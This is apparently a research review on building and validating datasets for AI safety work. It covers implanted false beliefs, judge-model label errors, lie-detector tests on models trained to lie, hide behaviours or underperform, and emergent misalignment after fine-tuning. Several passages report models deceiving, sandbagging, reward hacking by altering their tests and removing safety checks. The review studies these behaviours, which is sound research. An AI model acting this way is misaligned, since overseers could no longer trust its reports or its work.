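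Researchers can estimate before training whether a claim will take hold. Slocum and colleagues gave the original model multiple-choice questions and measured the probability it assigned to the false answers. On most of their tests, that probability explained nearly 60% of the variation in how well the claims took hold after training. Asking the model to rate each claim's plausibility was less informative.

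The realism of the documents mattered much less. The researchers began with poor documents that were vague, contradicted one another and contained placeholders such as "[Name Here]", then had Claude revise them. Making the documents consistent and more direct in stating the claim helped substantially, but making them look more realistic did little. Replacing invented experts and institutions with real ones made no difference. More varied documents helped the model apply a claim in new situations but had little effect on its answers to direct questions. These results concern implanted beliefs, and realism may matter more for a detector that has to work on real text.

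Smith and colleagues point out that even a belief that survives questioning might be a kind of role-play. Slocum and colleagues have some evidence against simple pretence. When they instructed a model to pretend that a claim was true, it did well on direct questions but tended to abandon the claim when told to scrutinise its reasoning. The models trained on documents mostly kept to the claim.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes training a model to accept whatever facts its prompt supplies, which would avoid training a new model for every claim. This worked better than prompting the original model, but the beliefs were too weak to withstand several turns of push-back.

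*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports an attempt to prevent emergent misalignment by implanting beliefs. About 56,000 documents described a world in which people had come to see reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in how a task is scored, as helpful for AI alignment. Training a model on them did not stop it from becoming misaligned when it learned to reward hack. Researchers who implant a belief to change a model's behaviour therefore have to test that behaviour as well as the model's answers about the belief.

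## Checking that the labels are true

An example can look real and still have the wrong label. Label validity is whether an example marked harmful, deceptive or safe really is so, and it depends partly on where the label came from. Labels given by instruction record what the researchers asked the generator to write, while labels given by verification record what a person, a program or a judge found when checking the result.

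Wang and colleagues labeled an answer in their bad-advice datasets as subtly incorrect if they had asked GPT-4o for a subtly incorrect answer. Askin and colleagues also asked for harmful answers, but kept only those that a judge scored as harmful.

### How each kind of label fails

A generator told to write bad advice can give good advice by accident. When asked for a subtly wrong tyre pressure, it might give the pressure the manufacturer recommends. It can also be wrong without being harmful, for example by telling a driver to stop and call a mechanic over a harmless rattle. If answers are labelled according to the instruction the generator was given, both of these would enter the dataset as harmful.

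Reviewers can catch wrong labels only if they know enough about the subject. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), participants rated medical answers from doctors and from an AI without knowing the source. They rated even the AI's low-accuracy answers about as valid, trustworthy and complete as the doctors' answers, and were similarly willing to act on them. Reviewers like these would mark much of a subtly wrong health dataset as safe.

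The harmless controls need checking too, because a generator prompted for correct answers still makes mistakes. Suppose 10% of the harmful set is harmless and 5% of the control set is harmful. The sets then differ by 85 percentage points in their share of harmful answers (90% against 5%) instead of 100, so a comparison will probably understate the effect of the harm. Errors that cluster in one topic can distort the results more. If most of the accidentally good advice in the harmful set is about pregnancy, the researchers may conclude that bad pregnancy advice has unusually mild effects.

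### Code analysers and security tests

Code should be the easiest case because researchers can check it automatically, but the simplest tool, a static analyser, can miss most insecure programs. Static analysers search code for patterns associated with known flaws without running it. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) compares them with independent security tests on Python programs from three language models. On one set of 140 tasks, the analysers flagged at most 5.6% of the programs that worked but were insecure. At that rate, a researcher who kept only the programs they flagged would discard nearly all of a dataset of insecure code, and one who used them to check secure controls would miss nearly every flaw.

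The analysers also raised false alarms. On another set of tasks, 47.6–61.2% of flagged programs were insecure, barely above the rate for all programs. On a set of web applications, the most frequent alert was for a network setting that the tasks required.

Code that triggers no alerts isn't necessarily safe either. Lunghi and colleagues tried several ways of using alerts to guide models as they wrote or revised code. On tasks chosen because analysers tend to flag the solutions, the models produced significantly more working programs without alerts in all 12 comparisons. A separate judge, which the researchers had validated against human labels, found a significant gain in security in only two of them.

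Analysers can also give different results for the same program. *PurpCode* (2025) describes a program in which CodeQL, a widely used analyser, reported a minor problem with a variable. CodeQL missed a flaw that could let the program use up a machine's resources, but another analyser, CodeGuru, found it.

Running attacks against the finished program gives stronger evidence, but each test covers only the weakness it targets. Human labels can have the same limit. For *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (2026), reviewers overseen by an expert labelled 1,080 programs by hand, checking each for the one weakness its task was designed to provoke. These labels are enough to test whether analysers find those weaknesses. But some of the "secure" programs might contain flaws the reviewers didn't look for, which would be a problem if another researcher used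 them as controls.

Combining methods is safer. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (2026) describes starting with CodeQL and adding custom scripts for weaknesses that its standard rules miss. The researchers then read every program to remove false alarms and look for weaknesses the tools had missed.

### Expert review, blind ratings and judges

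Advice has no equivalent of a security test, so researchers depend on readers to check the labels. Experts do this best, but they are slow and expensive. At two minutes per answer, an expert would need 200 hours to check 6,000 answers. A random sample of 300 would take ten hours and is usually enough to estimate the error rate. If the expert finds 15 wrong labels in the sample, the error rate in the whole dataset is probably between 3% and 8%.

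Reviewers should not know which label an answer should have. Someone who knows that an answer came from the harmful set will look for a fault and may find one in sound advice. To prevent this, researchers can mix harmful and control answers in random order and hide their origin. This removes the effect of expectations but can't make up for missing knowledge, since the participants in the medical study also didn't know the source.

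A judge model can read every example, so researchers often use one to check the whole dataset and have people check a sample of its decisions. Askin and colleagues had a human annotator label 400 randomly chosen answers and compared the labels with the decisions of their judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The annotator and the judge agreed on 92% of the advice, 88% of the summaries, 96% of the tutoring and 92% of the critiques. If the 400 answers were spread evenly over the four tasks, each figure comes from about 100 answers, and 92% is compatible with a true rate from about 85% to 96%. Agreement may have been lowest on summaries because harm by omission is difficult to spot, but the sample is too small to establish that summaries were harder to judge than advice.

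All 400 were test answers, and a different model wrote the training examples, so the judge may be better or worse at assessing those. Only one person annotated the answers, so we also can't tell how often two people would have agreed. On medical and financial questions, a person without training could miss the same errors as the judge.

Askin and colleagues also had Claude Haiku 4.5 rescore a sample of the answers. Its alignment scores had a correlation of 0.87 with Gemini's overall, and between 0.80 and 0.91 on individual tasks, where 1 is perfect. The two judges therefore ranked answers similarly, but they might still disagree about which ones to count as harmful. If Claude's scores were always 15 points higher, the correlation would be perfect, but an answer that Gemini scored at 20 would get 35 from Claude, above the cut-off of 30 for harmful answers.

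An overall agreement rate also hides the difference between two kinds of mistake, keeping a harmless answer and rejecting a harmful one. If only 10% of answers were harmful, a judge that called every answer harmless would agree with a perfect annotator 90% of the time. Researchers who want to know how many wrong labels remain in a filtered dataset need a separate rate for each kind of mistake.

### How many wrong labels survive a filter

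Researchers also need to know how many candidates were harmful before filtering. In an invented example, a judge screens 10,000 candidates and keeps 92% of the harmful ones and, by mistake, 8% of the harmless ones.

| | 80% of candidates harmful | 30% of candidates harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful candidates | 8,000 | 3,000 |
| Harmless candidates | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| Harmful and kept | 7,360 | 2,760 |
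| Harmless but kept | 160 | 560 |
| Total kept | 7,520 | 3,320 |
| Mislabelled share of the kept set | 2.1% | 16.9% |

The judge is equally accurate in both cases. The kept set is worse in the second because there were more harmless candidates to let through and fewer harmful ones to outnumber them. In general, if a share p of the candidates is harmful and the judge keeps a share h of the harmful ones and f of the harmless ones, then

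mislabelled share = (1 − p)f / (ph + (1 − p)f).

A generator that tends to avoid harmful text can make p very small. In the hate-speech study by Zhang and colleagues, only 3.6% of GPT-4o-mini's usable answers were hateful. Given 10,000 such answers, the judge in this example would keep 331 hateful texts and 771 harmless ones, so 70% of the kept set would be mislabelled.

If the judge keeps a share k of the candidates, researchers can estimate p as (k − f) / (h − f). In the second case above, k is 33.2%, so p is (0.332 − 0.08) / (0.92 − 0.08), or 30%. Readers of a paper can do the same calculation if it reports how many candidates the researchers generated and how many the judge kept. Askin and colleagues' paper omits the number of candidates, so readers can't do this for its dataset.

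### When the judge shares the generator's mistakes

The calculation treats the judge's factual errors as independent of the generator's, which is unlikely if both come from the same family of models. Suppose both were trained on the same false claim that a certain thyroid tablet works best with food, when patients should take it on an empty stomach. When asked for bad advice, the generator recommends an empty stomach, and the judge marks this correct answer as harmful. When asked for good advice, the generator recommends taking the tablet with breakfast, and the judge marks this wrong answer as good. Both answers are mislabelled, and the judge's scores don't reveal this.

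*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) found that models often make the same mistakes. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong answers. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. When the researchers used one model's answers to mark the others, wrong answers that matched that model's own were marked as correct. This overrated models less accurate than the one used for marking, especially those from the same family or company.

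This risk applies to Askin and colleagues' dataset, because two Gemini models wrote and filtered the candidates. Using Claude as a second judge, as they did for test answers, is sensible, but choosing a judge from another company may not help much. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had judges choose the better of two answers and measured how strongly their errors were correlated. The average correlation among leading models from different companies was 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among three Gemini models.

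Correlated errors make a second judge much less useful. In the 30% case above, suppose the researchers add a second judge with the same error rates and keep only what both judges accept. If the errors were independent, both judges would accept 0.64% of the harmless candidates (8% of 8%), and the mislabelled share would fall from 16.9% to 1.7%. If the errors had a correlation of 0.42, both judges would accept about 3.7% of the harmless candidates, and 9.0% of the kept set would be mislabelled.

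Larger panels have the same problem. Hossain and colleagues also tested ten judges, made by giving five small open models two styles of prompt each. They used a standard formula for the number of independent judges that would provide as much information as n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With ten judges and a correlation of 0.206, the result is 3.5. A unanimous vote is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, but this doesn't mean that three or four judges could replace the panel.

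Mixing strong and weak judges makes their errors more independent. The errors of leading models and small open ones had a correlation of only 0.07. However, the open models chose correctly just 66% of the time, compared with 89% for the leading ones. Adding five open judges to six leading ones raised the accuracy of the majority vote only from 90.0% to 91.5%.

Using a different type of automated judge may not solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a decision model, a separate kind of scoring system. Researchers therefore still need a set of examples whose labels they trust for reasons other than an automated judge's score. Kim and colleagues recommend using such a set to measure the judge's errors separately for each model it assesses. For a harmful dataset, that means checking a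 sample of the generator's own output, including some answers the judge rejected.

### Labels that depend on belief

A statement is a lie only if the model believes it is false, so checking the facts is not enough to confirm the label "lie". A model that names last year's champion as the current one because its training data ended too early is mistaken, not lying. Strategic deception requires a purpose as well as the belief that the statement is false.

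Smith and colleagues argue that researchers lack examples of strategic deception that they can label confidently. Their argument starts from how people attribute beliefs. An observer who knows what an animal wants can often work out what it believes from what it does. If a hungry dog creeps towards a table, it probably believes there is food on it. Researchers are unsure about both the goals and the beliefs of a language model, and its apparent beliefs shift with the prompt. In an ordinary conversation, the model also only produces text, so it rarely takes an action that could show its words to be insincere.

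An apparent lie may therefore have a cause other than strategy. It could be a reflex that training rewarded, as Smith and colleagues suspect in the loan-application case. The model could also be playing a role, or the prompt could have changed what it believes.

One of Smith and colleagues' cases comes from an early version of Liars' Bench, a collection of tests for lie detectors that Kretschmar and colleagues released in 2025. A user asks a multiple-choice biology question and says that the right answer will help them build a weapon, while a wrong answer will make the project fail. The model is told to reply with a single letter. If it picks a wrong answer to a question it normally gets right, it seems to have lied to prevent harm. But when Smith and colleagues tried this on Gemma 3 27B, the model often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the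 user's plan, which a model trying to fool the user would be unlikely to do. They think Gemma may have been combining its habit of refusing with the instruction to answer in one letter. They also acknowledge that a more capable model might deceive the user without revealing it. Kretschmar and colleagues have since made the prompts less heavy-handed.

Role-play causes a similar problem in MASK, a 2025 test of honesty. One prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who has to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied in the style of a novel, describing its own posture and gaze before giving the false assurance. When it was asked who would be most likely to write prompts like those in MASK, its answer was very often an AI researcher. It is unclear whether the model was lying or playing a part, as an actor does when saying something false on stage.

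In another test, Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival company's model, and it was very hard to persuade it otherwise. After a MASK scenario, by contrast, telling it to stop role-playing almost always made it identify itself as Gemini again. The researchers conclude that the Qwen prompt probably changed what the model believed about itself, in which case its false claim to be Qwen was honest.

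They discuss five ways around these problems and consider them useful but insufficient:

| Workaround | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|
| Label known falsehoods and ignore intent | Researchers still have to establish what the model believes, and it is unclear whether role-play counts as falsehood |
| Take labels from the model's written reasoning | Deception that the model never writes down gets the label "honest" |
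| Fine-tune a model to hold a known belief | Checking that it holds the belief requires the same uncertain methods |
| Study deceptive behaviour in realistic settings | Each case has more possible explanations, and current models may not deceive strategically there |
| Train detectors on simple deception and hope they generalise | Researchers can't test whether this works without examples of strategic deception |

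Smith and colleagues regard written reasoning as a sound source of labels for current models, which struggle to carry out complicated deception without writing out a plan. They expect written reasoning to become less reliable as models improve.

### Do models trained to lie believe otherwise?

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, surveyed seven families of openly available models that other researchers had trained to lie, hide something or underperform on purpose. For most of the families, it found limited evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said. So when a lie detector doesn't flag a statement from one of these models, nobody can tell whether it missed a lie or correctly found none.

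For three of the families, including the 56 systems in AuditBench, the original researchers had verified only the behaviour. That is enough for testing auditors but not for testing lie detectors, because a model that flatters users and denies it may have learned both habits without connecting them, so its denial may not be a lie.

Some other families came with evidence that can be explained in two ways. In one family, a model gives hints about a secret word that it never says. The word is absent from the training data and the hints clearly point to it, which suggests that the model has inferred the word. But the model could also have learned which hints to give without representing the word itself.

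Asking such models about themselves is not a reliable check either. Many are based on Llama 3.3 70B. When Cooney and colleagues asked the original version of that model about four AuditBench behaviours that nobody had trained it to show, 17.5–20% of its answers were false confessions. The rate was at most 2.5% for two Qwen models.

To get better examples, Cooney and colleagues trained 13 replacement models from two Qwen models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They used seven hidden behaviours, such as inventing academic citations, underperforming in mathematics when the question is in English, or assuming that the user is a woman. One combination of model and behaviour failed because the model did not lie consistently enough.

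For each behaviour, the researchers wrote instructions describing what the model should do and how it should deny doing it. Claude Opus 4.7 then wrote about 2,000 questions, and the Qwen model answered them while following the instructions. The researchers removed any answer whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief, and GPT-5.5 made small corrections. Finally, they deleted the instructions and fine-tuned the model on the remaining reasoning and answers. When one of the resulting models is asked to translate a sentence into French, it reasons that the user is female and chooses the feminine form of the verb. When asked directly about the user's gender, it reasons that it knows the gender but should deny knowing it, and then denies it.

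Because the training data included the reasoning, a model might have learned only to write such sentences. Cooney and colleagues therefore tested some of the models on new kinds of question where the belief was relevant but not asked about. Of the models trained to assume a gender, the older Qwen version did so in 60% of cases and the newer one in 78%. These rates didn't need to reach 100%, since a model can often answer properly without using the belief. In the same test, a Liars' Bench model trained to assume a male user did so in 49% of cases. An earlier model trained to assume a female user assumed a male one in 23% of cases. The two mathematics models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of the new questions.

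The researchers then compared four lie detectors on ordinary models told to lie and on the 13 trained ones. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing scores 0.5. The three detectors that use a model's activations or answer probabilities fell from medians of 0.81–0.85 on the ordinary models to 0.50–0.65 on the trained ones. The fourth, a judge that read the model's reasoning, did best on the trained models, at 0.82.

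That comparison favours the judge. Cooney and colleagues kept only training examples in which the belief was visible in the reasoning, so a detector that reads the reasoning was bound to do well. They describe this as part of a more general circularity. Researchers can prove that a model believes something other than what it says only by detecting the lie with some method, so every verified test set consists of lies that at least one method can detect. Such test sets omit the lies that no current method can detect, which may be the most worrying ones.

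How much this matters depends on what the detector is for. An auditor who wants a warning of possible misconduct can use a detector that responds to something correlated with lying, and judge it by whether it helps find misconduct. But a safety argument that a model almost certainly has no hidden goal depends on a claim about the model's beliefs, and Cooney and colleagues think current detectors are far from supporting such a claim.

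Some labels in existing tests are also wrong for the simpler reason that the answer key is wrong. The weapon-related questions in Liars' Bench come from a collection called WMDP. Cooney and colleagues had a helpful-only model check WMDP, and it flagged about 30% of the questions, mostly for incorrect listed answers. Their own spot checks suggested a similar error rate. If the listed answer is wrong, a model that chooses the correct one can look as if it is lying.

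They then checked the Llama 3.3 70B examples in Liars' Bench that use these questions. The helpful-only model disputed the listed answer in 13% of the examples labelled honest and 34% of those labelled as lies. The model can be wrong. In another research group's version of the data, it called only one answer incorrect, and the researchers disagreed. But if even half of its objections to the supposed lies are right, about one in six of those labels is based on a wrong listed answer.

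### Labelling lies by contradiction

In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a study on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tried to collect lies from models that nobody had specially trained to lie. They built 12 kinds of situation that pressured a model to say something false, and gathered about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families.

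They first ask the model a neutral question to record what it appears to believe. They then ask again under pressure, for example by making the model a company's spokesperson or threatening to shut it down if it plays chess too well. If the new answer contradicts the first, it becomes a candidate lie. GPT-5 then judges each candidate with full information about the correct answer and how the example arose.

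The review changed about 25% of the labels. The largest problem was sycophancy, where the first labels counted any switch to the user's opinion as a lie. But models sometimes change their answers at random, and some of those changes happen to match the user's opinion. For a related category, in which a model favours statements presented as its own, 46% of the labels were unstable.

Hopkins and colleagues chose GPT-5 from five candidate judges because it agreed most often with a human annotator. It matched the annotator on all the sycophancy examples, 80% of the factual lies, 70% of the cases of misleading reasoning and 60% of the games. But most categories had only ten examples, and eight matches out of ten are compatible with a true rate from about 49% to 94%. The published comparison with the annotator also leaves out the category in which 46% of labels were unstable. For that category,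 they report only that GPT-5 agreed with the majority of the five judges 95% of the time, which is weak support if the judges make the same mistakes.

Even a perfectly consistent judge would not have settled the question of intent, because it was instructed to decide from the content and not to infer intent. In one of the 12 situations, the model sees examples in which a star marks the correct option. It then chooses a starred wrong option and justifies the choice from the subject matter without mentioning the star. This is labeled a lie about its reasoning. Hopkins and colleagues point out that the model may have no access to the real cause of its choice, in which case it is making up an explanation rather than hiding the real one.

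This uncertainty makes Hopkins and colleagues' main result harder to interpret. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to recognise lies, and AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie used in training but reached only 0.70–0.75 on other types. The detectors may have failed to learn what the lies have in common, or the examples may have little in common because some are lies, some are reflexes and some are sincere statements by a model whose beliefs the prompt has changed. Hopkins and colleagues consider both explanations but can't tell from their data which is correct. Their labels for factual questions are easier to defend as labels of inconsistency than of lying, because the model said one thing when asked neutrally and the opposite under pressure, which is a fault whether or not it was lying.

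## Whether fine-tuning results come from the harm or from the generator's writing

A dataset with correct labels can still mislead researchers if it contains an unusual kind of error. When Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a subtly wrong answer about nosebleeds, it could probably have given the right one, and it wrote like someone giving bad advice on purpose. A pharmacist who misremembers a dose writes differently, because the rest of the answer is a sincere attempt to help.

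A model fine-tuned on GPT-4o's wrong answers may learn the persona that GPT-4o adopted to write them. That could explain why a model trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. If so, the result would hold for bad advice written on request but not necessarily for mistakes that arise naturally. Developers have more reason to worry about natural mistakes, since ordinary training data contains many of them and little deliberately bad advice. Yet Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* that language models wrote all the datasets known to cause emergent misalignment.

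### Fine-tuning on people's mistakes

Wang and colleagues looked for the effect in human-written text. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on three kinds of flawed material and compared each with a control from a similar source.

| Material | Flawed dataset | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Functions from real software | 6,000 with security flaws | 6,000 secure ones |
| Mathematics | 5,039 low-quality answers | 3,516 high-quality answers |
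| General questions and answers | 1,876 faulty examples | 6,000 sound examples |

The researchers also used four harmless datasets with no flawed counterpart: 5,000 mathematics examples, 5,000 programming problems, and 6,000 functions each in Python and C#. The general questions are a weak test of the effect of wrong answers, because the researchers chose the flawed examples for other faults, such as referring to a graph the model couldn't see or breaking OpenAI's content rules.

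Training GPT-4o on human data, whether flawed or harmless, could make it incoherent within 5 to 10 steps, and its misalignment score rose at the same time. One model trained on ordinary Python functions gave misaligned answers 2% of the time and incoherent answers 8% of the time. When a user asked how to keep a neighbour off the lawn, it suggested a "no trespassing" sign and, if that failed, urinating on the lawn every morning. Wang and colleagues describe such answers as less clearly malicious than those from models trained on synthetic bad advice, and some barely made sense.

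The researchers then excluded models that gave too many incoherent answers, with limits of 5% under their main definition and 15% under a looser one. Among the remaining versions of the standard GPT-4o, misalignment was below 1% for every dataset. Flawed data produced slightly more misalignment than the controls on average, but not consistently. The "toxic persona" feature, which becomes strongly active after training on synthetic bad advice, was barely active in these models. Wang and colleagues conclude that the human data probably caused a different problem from emergent misalignment.

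When GPT-4o lightly edited some of the human answers, both incoherence and misalignment fell. If a language model's wording were enough to cause misalignment, the edits should have increased it. But GPT-4o was only tidying someone else's text and had no instruction to give bad advice, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of the persona a model adopts when asked to be wrong.

The near absence of misalignment may also be due to limited training. The comparison between flawed and sound human data used models from training steps 5 to 15, before they became overwhelmingly incoherent. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that misalignment usually increases as training loss falls, that is, as the model gets better at predicting the training answers. A model that becomes incoherent after a few steps may never learn the errors well enough for them to affect its other behaviour.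 A fairer comparison would use human and synthetic datasets that the models had learned equally well.

Wang and colleagues' 44 test questions could also have missed misalignment, because none of their categories is programming. A model trained on vulnerable human code could pass them and still misbehave when asked for code. *Conditional misalignment* found this pattern in models trained on insecure code and then on harmless examples, and again with a different harmless dataset and with the open model DeepSeek-V3.1. Wang and colleagues don't rule out emergent misalignment from human data, especially if the data is more clearly malicious.

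### Separating the author from the intention

OpenAI's human and synthetic datasets differ in more than authorship. A programmer who leaves a security hole usually doesn't mean to, while GPT-4o wrote its errors because the researchers asked for them. To separate the two differences, researchers would need four datasets:

| | Deliberate errors | Honest errors |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | Clinicians write subtly wrong advice for the study | People answer sincerely and get it wrong |
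| Written by a model | A generator gives wrong answers on request | A model tries to answer correctly and gets it wrong |

If misalignment depends on whether a model wrote the data, both model-written datasets should cause it. If it depends on whether the errors are deliberate, both datasets of deliberate errors should cause it. If only the model's deliberate errors cause it, the most likely explanation is the persona that generators adopt on request. In that case, the effects of requested bad advice would poorly predict the effects of ordinary mistakes.

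The four datasets would need the same questions, similar formats and errors of similar severity. Researchers can collect honest model errors fairly easily by asking a model for correct answers and having experts find the wrong ones. These errors will cluster on difficult questions, so the researchers should then request deliberately wrong answers to the same questions. The main expense would be paying people to write thousands of convincing bad answers.

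No published study appears to have made the full comparison, but the effect does at least occur with a generator other than GPT-4o. Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned four open models on harmful medical, legal and security advice written by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Between 17% and 35% of the models' answers to the eight standard questions were misaligned, compared with at most 0.4% after training on harmless answers. The side effects that Ye and colleagues found appeared in several model families, so the generator and the trained model needn't be related. However, Claude, like GPT-4o, was writing harmful answers on purpose.

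The medical answers came from a collection that Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) also used in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*. They mixed harmful medical answers into ordinary training data and tested whether models contradicted their own beliefs under pressure. With 1% harmful data, Qwen2.5-7B's honesty score fell by about a quarter from its original level, and Llama 3.1 8B's fell by 8%. In a second test, deception did not rise steadily with the share of harmful data. Llama was deceptive in 25.7% of cases after training on ordinary data alone, 21.1% with 5% harmful data and 30.6% with 30%. The amount of requested bad advice needed to cause dishonesty evidently varies widely by model and test.

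### Human web pages and generated answers

Vetter and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of authorship by comparing human and generated text on the same subjects. They first looked for features, or patterns of internal activity, that grew stronger after harmful fine-tuning. They amplified these features to see which ones caused misaligned answers, then searched a million web pages for text that activated those features. The results included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of coercive relationships and sarcastic opinion pieces.

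For three of the features, the researchers had a small Llama model write a user request to go with each page, and they kept the 1,000 best pairs. In one version of the data, GPT-4o-mini removed leftover web formatting but kept the human author's content and tone. In another, GPT-4o-mini used the page only as inspiration for a new question and answer. As a control, the researchers generated questions and answers from randomly chosen pages. The table shows the share of misaligned answers from two Gemma models after training on 1,000 pairs at the same learning rate.

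| Training data | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Human text from selected pages | 2.3% | 4.6% |
| Generated answers inspired by selected pages | 6.3% | 10.4% |
| Generated answers inspired by random pages | 3.8% | 4.0% |

As in OpenAI's experiment, models trained on the human text often gave incoherent answers. The rate was 73% for Gemma 2 and 32% for Gemma 3, compared with 16% and 10% after training on generated answers based on the same pages. The few misaligned answers after training on human text are therefore weak evidence of emergent misalignment.

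Vetter and colleagues conclude that the content of the selected pages contributed more to the effect than the style and format of the generated answers. The Gemma 3 results fit that conclusion, since random pages produced 38% as much misalignment as selected ones. In Gemma 2, random pages produced 60% as much, so style and format may have mattered more than content in that model.

The comparison can't separate style from format. GPT-4o-mini wrote answers to a user, whereas the human-written text came from web pages about villains, which aren't answers even with a suitable request placed in front of them. Vetter and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using human-written answers about the same material, which would show whether the models failed to learn because a person wrote the text or because it didn't look like an assistant's reply.

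### Falsehoods that the model doesn't believe

*Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) proposes that misalignment comes from training a model to assert what it believes to be false. One of its experiments comes close to comparing a model's deliberate and honest errors.

The researchers chose 12 facts from recent events for which Qwen3.6-27B strongly preferred the true outcome, and generated two datasets asserting the same false outcome for each. For the "instructed" dataset, they told the generator to answer according to the false outcome and never admit it was false. For the "immersive" dataset, they described a world in which the false outcome had happened, along with its consequences, and told the generator that it knew this to be true. They deleted the instructions before fine-tuning. The instructed dataset caused more misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts.

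To explain the difference, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used a probe to measure how strongly each fine-tuned model still favoured the true statement over the false one. For the instructed datasets, this measure correlated at 0.96 with misalignment on Betley and colleagues' questions, excluding an outlying fact about Pluto. Models trained on the immersive datasets usually represented the false statement as true, so their outputs conflicted less with their internal representations.

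The generator's attitude could also explain the result. In the instructed version, the generator knowingly kept up a falsehood, and its answers may have shown signs of this. A simple word-counting classifier could tell the two datasets apart, so their wording differed, but the experiment doesn't show whether the trained model responded to those differences. On either explanation, the same false claim can have different effects depending on how the generator presents it.

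In another experiment, the researchers asked a model for incorrect answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, then had it rewrite each answer three times, making it more wrong each time. GPT-4.1-mini rated how wrong each version was, and the researchers sorted the versions into five groups. When a model was trained on the mildest group of mathematics answers, 4% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with over 60% for the worst group. The trained model gave wrong answers to new mathematics questions, but still assigned higher probability to the true answers in multiple-choice tests.

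The same pattern held in the other three subjects, with correlations above 0.8 between the original model's disbelief and the fine-tuned model's misalignment on Betley and colleagues' questions. But the worst answers will usually have come from repeated requests to be worse, so the generator's persona may have become more extreme as the errors did. Training on honest errors of varying severity would help to separate the effects of the errors from those of the persona.

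If disbelief is the cause, OpenAI's human data might have had little effect because GPT-4o didn't detect many of the errors. Subtle flaws in a function are easy to miss without the rest of the program. This explanation doesn't depend on who wrote the text, and researchers could test it by measuring how confidently GPT-4o rejects each human answer before training the model on it.

### Reinforcement learning as a test

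A more direct way to rule out the generator's writing as the cause is to train the model without giving it answers to imitate. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores each one, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. A score contains far less information than a written answer, so the model can't learn a generator's vocabulary and tone from it.

Wang and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3-mini, and a helpful-only version of it, on programming tasks and on questions about health, law and car maintenance. The graders were models instructed to reward either inaccurate or accurate answers. Every model except the one rewarded for wrong health advice eventually earned close to the maximum score. Because long training caused incoherence, the researchers tested the latest version of each model that stayed within their incoherence limits.

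Rewarding inaccurate answers caused significant misalignment in many of the subject areas, with more in the helpful-only model than in the standard one. Another persona also appeared in the reasoning some models wrote before answering. A model trained to write insecure code had a "bad boy persona" in its reasoning, while the original o3-mini's reasoning often included its role as ChatGPT. No generator had supplied these personas in the training answers, so they must have come from what the models had already learned.

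The reinforcement learning result is strong evidence that emergent misalignment doesn't require text written by a generator. It doesn't show that ordinary mistakes would cause emergent misalignment, because the grader still rewarded the model for being wrong. A model can earn that reward reliably only if it knows the right answer and avoids it, so its errors are still deliberate, much as GPT-4o's were when it wrote the synthetic datasets.

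### Misconduct that nobody requested

Reward hacking comes closer to a natural fault, because the developer wants a correct solution and the model gets a high score without one. Wang and colleagues examined a model from the o3-mini family that had trained on programming problems with a weak grader, which did not detect when the model altered the tests for its own code. By the end of training, the model cheated about 80% of the time. With a stricter grader, the same model rarely tried to cheat.

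Both versions scored zero on the main misalignment test. But the cheating model was more likely to give confident answers that required tools it didn't have, and to remove safety checks when trying to make a system more efficient. It was no more likely to invent facts about events after its training data ended. GPT-4o fine-tuned on 6,000 synthetic examples of cheating became worse on all three of these tests, and also scored zero for broad misalignment. Training on unrequested cheating therefore led to other kinds of dishonesty, but not to the open malice that followed training on bad advice.

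In 2025, Anthropic researchers reported a more serious result, which Villegas-Suarez and colleagues cite as evidence that reward hacking can cause emergent misalignment in the reinforcement learning a company uses for its own models. The researchers told the model about the hacks through synthetic documents or prompts. Training on the documents could also pass on the generator's habits. A prompt avoids this because the model isn't trained to reproduce it, but it still gives the model an idea it might not have found alone.

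Hu and colleagues instead trained a model further on its own conversations. They collected about 20,000 conversations with simulated users, who had ordinary or biased views, along with the users' feedback. When 10% of the users were biased, the model became markedly less honest. The users' reactions encouraged the bad answers, so the researchers didn't have to request them from a generator. However, simulated users may give more consistent feedback than real people.

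In the clearest commercial case, Claude Opus 4.7's fine-tuning included training in business skills that made it less honest, although its developers had not set out to teach dishonesty. Anthropic left this training out of the next version, Opus 4.8, and lists honesty among that model's most prominent improvements. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8: The System Card*, notes that the new model became somewhat worse at handling adversarial situations and resisting instructions hidden in the material it reads, and thinks this is probably because of the missing training.

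The business data may not explain all of Opus 4.7's dishonesty. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview also used deceptive practices in a simulated vending business. Released models can differ in many ways, so a proper test would train the same model with and without the business data. Still, the case is a reason to look beyond openly harmful examples, though it doesn't show whether such side effects depend on who wrote the data.

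### Emergent misalignment as ordinary learning

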